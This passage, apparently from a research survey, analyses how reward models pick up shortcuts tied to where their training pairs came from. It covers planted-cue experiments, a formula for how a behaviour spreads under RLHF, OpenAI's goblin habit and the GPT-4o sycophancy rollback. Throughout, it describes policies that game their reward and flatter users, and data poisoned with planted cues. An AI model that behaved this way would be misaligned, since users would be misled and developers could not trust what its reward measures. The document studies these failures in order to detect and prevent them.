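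Theoretical results on these methods depend on the same condition. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in a new domain is at most the error in the old one plus a term that grows with the distance between the domains, but the proof assumes a single true reward for both. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, show how to recover the largest set of underlying factors that are independent of a named nuisance variable. If that variable is the source, the method discards anything that varies with it. In a mixture of HH-RLHF's helpfulness and red-teaming sets, that could include information about whether a request is dangerous.

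Ng and colleagues also describe a version that needs no named variable and keeps the factors that all raters share. It assumes that no spurious factor influences every rater. If every rater liked padding, this version would keep that preference as if it were a real standard.

A developer can avoid much of this loss by giving the reward model the standard explicitly, for example by adding the raters' instructions to the prompt. The adversary then compares only sources with the same task and instructions, so it removes the remaining traces of origin without erasing the standard. The developer chooses which instructions to supply when training a policy. The reward model would still lose any differences in taste that the instructions don't mention.

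### Choosing among the repairs

None of these experiments measured whether a reward model relied less on a pair's source after the repair, so the third column below is an inference from how each method works.

| What the developer has | Method | Likely effect on a source shortcut | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source or generator labels and a suspected rule | Group-robust training, with separate groups for pairs that break the rule | Takes away the benefit of the rule | Gives extra weight to mislabelled pairs |
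| Labels for sources that share a standard | Adversarial removal | Makes the source harder to recognise, but a rule may survive | Erases real differences if the standards don't match |
| Surface features that can be measured | Ye's penalty, calculated within each source | Weakens rules based on those features | Penalises features that go with quality |
| Reliable harmless edits, such as restyled prompts | DynaCF's reweighting | Reduces the influence of pairs that teach the rule | Discards most of a source if all its pairs are affected |
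| Only the preference pairs | Representation anchoring | Uncertain, because the original model may already encode the source | Leaves most of the gap between datasets |
| A finished model and contrasting examples | Null-space projection | Weakens a preference that is the same in every source | Leaves source-specific rules and may shift the policy to another bias |

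## Checking whether a trained policy exploits the shortcut

A reward model can rely on where its training pairs came from without affecting the policy, for example if the policy never writes the kind of answer that the shortcut favours. A policy can also develop a bad habit for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Showing that a source shortcut caused reward hacking therefore requires evidence for each step between the training pairs and people's opinion of the trained policy.

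### The steps from a cue to reward hacking

| Step | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The preference pairs contain the cue | Knowing the source or generator helps a simple predictor pick the winner |
| The reward model uses the cue | The score changes when the cue changes and the quality stays the same |
| The policy can produce the cue | Some of the policy's answers already show it before training |
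| Training makes the policy produce more of it | The cue becomes more common than it does under a reward model without the shortcut |
| People don't like the result better | Raters who don't know which policy wrote which answer see no improvement |

Partial-input tests and source classifiers cover the first step, and restyled prompts and comparisons with human votes cover the second. Benchmark accuracy can't replace the later steps. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. Of the 30 published repairs they surveyed, 13 were reported without any measurement of the quality of the resulting policy's answers.

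The fourth step needs a second reward model for comparison, because a feature can spread just because it appears in the policy's better answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that a planted word became more common in policies trained on a biased reward model. In another test, the word became more common even under reward models that did not favour it. Counting emojis before and after training therefore can't show that the reward model favours them.

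### What a policy can exploit

A policy can exploit a preference for a particular generator by imitating that generator's style. How far the style spreads depends partly on how often the policy already uses it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for the spread of any behaviour when training reaches the exact optimum of the standard objective. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that show the behaviour before training. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting. The share then changes by

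$$\Delta p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If $p$ is zero, the behaviour's frequency stays at zero, however highly the reward model scores it. Suppose a style adds 0.5 to every score, is otherwise unrelated to the score, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Then $m_1$ is $e^5 \approx 148$ times $m_0$. A style that appears in 1% of answers before training appears in 60% afterwards, and one that starts at 20% reaches 97%. Real training uses a limited number of sampled answers and usually stops short of the optimum, so a very rare style may spread much less than the formula predicts.

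A policy can also exploit the shortcut by copying only part of a generator's style, such as its opening phrase or emojis. The small Gemma model that reward models overrated in the CHARM experiments may have picked up its style this way, since its developers had trained it further on preference data, but its high scores alone aren't enough to show that.

A rule that depends on the source works differently, because the policy controls the surface feature $s(y)$ but not the prompt, which determines which correction $g_d$ applies. If a reward model favours long answers to prompts like those in Anthropic Helpful and short answers to prompts like those in RAIL, the policy should learn to write more for the first kind and less for the second. Suppose its answers grow by 40 tokens on half the prompts and shrink by 40 on the other half. The average length stays the same, so a developer who checks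 only the average will miss the change. A better check is to give the trained policy the same request in the styles of two sources and compare the answers.

Such a rule may spread beyond the prompts that trigger it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

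OpenAI used this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as training went on, creature words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own answers can spread such a habit further. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did.

OpenAI's goblin case shows that a policy can carry a habit from rewarded prompts to others. The reward was meant to encourage a personality, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it depended on the source of a comparison. But if a trained policy treats two prompt styles alike, its reward model may still have a source-specific rule, because a habit rewarded in one style may have spread to the other.

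### Planting a cue and following it

The clearest way to test cause and effect is to add a useless cue to the training data. Liu and colleagues did this when testing RRM, their method of adding borrowed answers to the training pairs. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before the chosen answer in 10% of pairs, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM model on this data.

Each reward model picked the answer to which it gave its highest score from 8 or 64 that a Gemma model had generated for each AlpacaEval prompt. The phrase was added to each answer at random, with a probability between 5% and 50%, so it had no connection with the answer's quality. The ordinary model's picks contained the phrase more often than the RRM model's did.

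Best-of-n sampling can greatly amplify such a preference. Suppose 5% of answers contain the phrase. If the phrase doesn't affect the reward model's scores, about 5% of the selected answers will contain it. If answers with the phrase always score higher than those without it, the selected answer will contain it whenever at least one of the n answers does. The chance of that is $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$ with eight answers and 96% with 64.

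This experiment traces the cue from the data to the selected answers. Because the experimenters supplied the phrase themselves, it doesn't show whether a policy would learn to write the phrase. It also doesn't show whether people would find the selected answers worse.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) went on to train policies. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed those containing bold text or lists, and added a few in which the chosen answer had one of these formats and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format.

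| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The original dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 100 planted pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the first reward model probably had a slight preference for bold text, even though its training data contained none. The rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be due to chance, but the rises to 88.0% for bold text and 71.5% for lists could not.

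The team then took a Llama model that rarely used bold text and trained it with a reward model whose training data included both kinds of planted pairs. They tried one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with new answers from the policy in each round, and PPO. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate |
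|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The policy learned to use much more bold formatting over three rounds of DPO than over one, even though both used the same total number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy can find and exploit a preference more efficiently when it keeps generating new answers and having them scored. Adding bold text is also easier than writing a better answer.

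Some of this increase would probably have happened without the planted pairs. Two other teams used their own reward models to train policies from the same starting model, and those policies used bold text in 41.5% and 7.9% of answers. In a separate DPO experiment with another Llama model, both formats became more common even when the reward model's training data contained no planted pairs. Planting bold pairs increased bold text further, which is better evidence that the planted data affected the policy.

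The paper's headline figure of less than 1% applies to the reward models. The reward models in the DPO experiments had at least 1.4% planted data, so the results don't show that a smaller amount would have changed a policy.

The AlpacaEval scores don't show whether people would prefer the new policies, and no human raters judged the policies' answers in this experiment. The benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, and in the team's own test GPT-4 Turbo chose the bolded version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time. The higher win rates could reflect better answers, more formatting or both.

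Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues in training data but didn't use a reward model. They compared DPO with KTO, a preference method that doesn't need paired answers, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on good answers. In one dataset of questions about a passage, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. The team trained 162 Llama models of three sizes, with each of nine patterns planted in either 10% or 90% of the data.

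Models trained on 90% planted data were often less accurate than those trained on 10%, but some did equally well or slightly better, so a strong cue in the data doesn't always lead to a worse policy. On questions about a passage with planted words or dates, supervised fine-tuning tended to score about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods. In mathematics, the preference methods did better. The team measured task accuracy, which can fall for reasons other than the policy copying the cue.

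None of these cues identified a dataset or a generator. The closest evidence for a generator cue is the DPO experiment on harmful requests described earlier, but that experiment changed both the labelling method and the writers.

### Earlier evidence on length and ensembles

Length was one of the first examples of this problem that researchers studied closely in language models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examined it, and Lamparth and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that reward models' scores rise with length and that policies trained on those scores become wordier.

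Best-of-n results from Liu and colleagues show why it is hard to decide whether this counts as hacking. The win rates below are measured against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval.

| Answers to choose from | Reward model | Average length, in characters | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ordinary | 3,072 | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| 8 | RRM | 1,770 | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6% | 40.5% |
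| 64 | RRM | 1,770 | 63.0% | 62.8% |

The ordinary reward model chose much longer answers, but it also chose better ones. Choosing from 64 answers instead of 8 raised both of its win rates without making the chosen answers longer. A reward model that looked only at length would have picked longer answers from the larger set.

The two win rates can also rank policies differently. Liu's team trained one policy with DPO on labels from the ordinary reward model and another on labels from ODIN, a reward model designed to separate length from quality. The first policy had the higher unadjusted win rate, 41.1% to 37.1%, but after the adjustment the ODIN policy led by 48.3% to 33.5%. Which policy is better depends on whether the judge's preference for long answers reflects something people want.

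Another early idea was to score answers with several reward models, in the hope that a policy could not exploit all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. An ensemble is unlikely to help much with a source shortcut if all its members were trained on the same pairs, because learning the shortcut helps each of them fit those pairs. Suppose five reward models add between 0.9 and 1.2 points for one generator's style and otherwise agree. Taking the lowest score still leaves a bonus of at least 0.9. Reward models trained on different sources would be more likely to disagree about the style.

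### The ChatGPT sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

One suspected cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

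OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A brief blind comparison can therefore miss harm that appears only when people rely on a model for longer.

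The rollback is evidence that reward signals can push a policy towards flattery, but it doesn't involve a source shortcut. If the ratings caused the flattery, it was probably because users gave agreeable answers higher ratings.

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward model scores and flattery more directly. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

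The team then used best-of-n on prompts where the reward model favoured agreeing with the user's mistake and on prompts where it favoured correcting it. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the mistake in the first group and less likely in the second. The team had measured the reward model's preference on replies from a different model, and that preference still predicted the direction of change for this policy.

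A developer could use the same design for a source shortcut. They would first use one model's answers to measure how much the reward model favours padding on each prompt. They would then run best-of-n with another model and check whether padding increases on the prompts where the reward model favours it and decreases on the rest. If the prompts' apparent sources predict whether padding increases or decreases, the source-specific rule is affecting which answers the policy returns.

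### Explanations other than a source shortcut

Raters may simply like the feature. In nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to favour both lists and length, though the differences don't prove that people value either for its own sake.

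Flattery may also win more often in some datasets than in others because their raters differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because raters may share the mistaken belief in their own question. If they are right, flattery should win more often in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers judged answers to their own prompts, than in a dataset with separate raters. A reward model that favoured flattery only on HH-RLHF prompts would then be reproducing a real difference between the raters.

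A second possibility is that the policy has moved beyond the range where the reward model is accurate. The reward model learned from answers by certain generators, and a policy under strong optimization pressure may write answers unlike any of theirs. The reward model can misjudge those answers for reasons unrelated to the origin of the training pairs.

Testing several strengths of optimisation can help distinguish a shortcut from errors on unusual answers. Shapira's team show that when optimisation is weak, a behaviour spreads if answers showing it score higher on average than the rest. A general preference for a generator's style should therefore appear even with only two or four answers to choose from, while errors on unusual answers should matter mainly with many answers or late in training. The distinction isn't perfect, since a few answers with extremely high scores can reverse the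 direction of change under strong optimisation.

The goal itself may also be wrong because the raters' instructions leave out something important, such as checking facts. Then, even if raters follow the instructions faithfully and the reward model predicts their choices well, the policy's answers would contain more errors and still please raters who had the same instructions.

| Explanation | If the source cue is removed from training | What blind raters think of the policy |
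|---|---|---|
| Source shortcut | The habit shrinks or disappears | They see no improvement from it |
| Raters like the feature | The habit remains | They prefer it |
| Optimisation beyond the reward model's range | The habit remains, mostly under strong optimisation | They dislike it |
| Wrong goal | The habit remains | They like it under the original instructions, but a fact-check or another outside standard finds a problem |

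Several explanations can be true of the same policy, and surface features often occur together. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A policy rewarded for short answers might therefore also become more agreeable, so suppressing one bias could strengthen another.

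### An experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to train two sets of reward models on data that differ only in whether the source cue predicts the winner, then train the same starting policy against each reward model. If the cue is which model generated an answer, models A and B would each write several answers to every prompt, and raters would compare A's answers with B's. For many prompts, A would then win some pairs and B would win others.

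The developer builds two training sets from these pairs, with the same prompts and the same number of pairs. A wins 80% of the time in the first set and half the time in the second, so recognising A helps predict the winner only in the first. The sets should also match on how clearly the raters preferred the winner and on the difference in length. Rating every pair a second time would help ensure that neither set has more labelling errors than the other.

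To test for a source-specific rule, the developer writes each request in the styles of two sources. In one training set, the longer answer wins 70% of the time under one style and 30% under the other. In the other set, it wins half the time under both styles. Longer answers win equally often overall in the two sets, so the sets differ only in whether the prompt's style predicts which length wins.

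Before training any policy, the developer checks that the reward models differ as intended. If those trained on the first set don't favour A's style or switch their preference for length, they haven't learned the shortcut, and the rest of the experiment can't test its effect. The reward models trained on each set also need to give scores with the same spread, since the spread affects how strongly training changes the policy.

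Every policy then starts from the same model and trains on the same prompts with the same algorithm. The starting model must sometimes write in A's style, or there will be little for training to amplify. Results can vary between runs, so the developer should train at least five reward models on each set and one policy on each reward model. At several points in training, the developer can use a source classifier to measure how much the policies' answers resemble A's.

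People who did not label the training data then compare the two groups of policies' answers to new prompts. They see the answers in random order and don't know which policy wrote which. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for one pair of policies is about three percentage points. A separate group of people checks the answers for factual errors, which would help detect a wrong goal that the raters share.

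If the policies trained on the first set write more like A and people prefer the other policies' answers, the cue has caused reward hacking. If they write more like A but people like both groups' answers equally, the policies have exploited the cue without making their answers worse than the other group's. If both groups write equally like A, the shortcut in the reward model has not affected the policies in this way, although the groups could still differ in other habits.

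If people prefer the policies from the second set, another comparison can show why. An editor removes A's stock phrases and formatting from the other policies' answers without changing their content, and new raters repeat the comparison. If the edited answers do as well as the second set's, people disliked the style itself. If raters still prefer the second set's answers, the other policies probably learned to imitate A instead of learning to write better answers.
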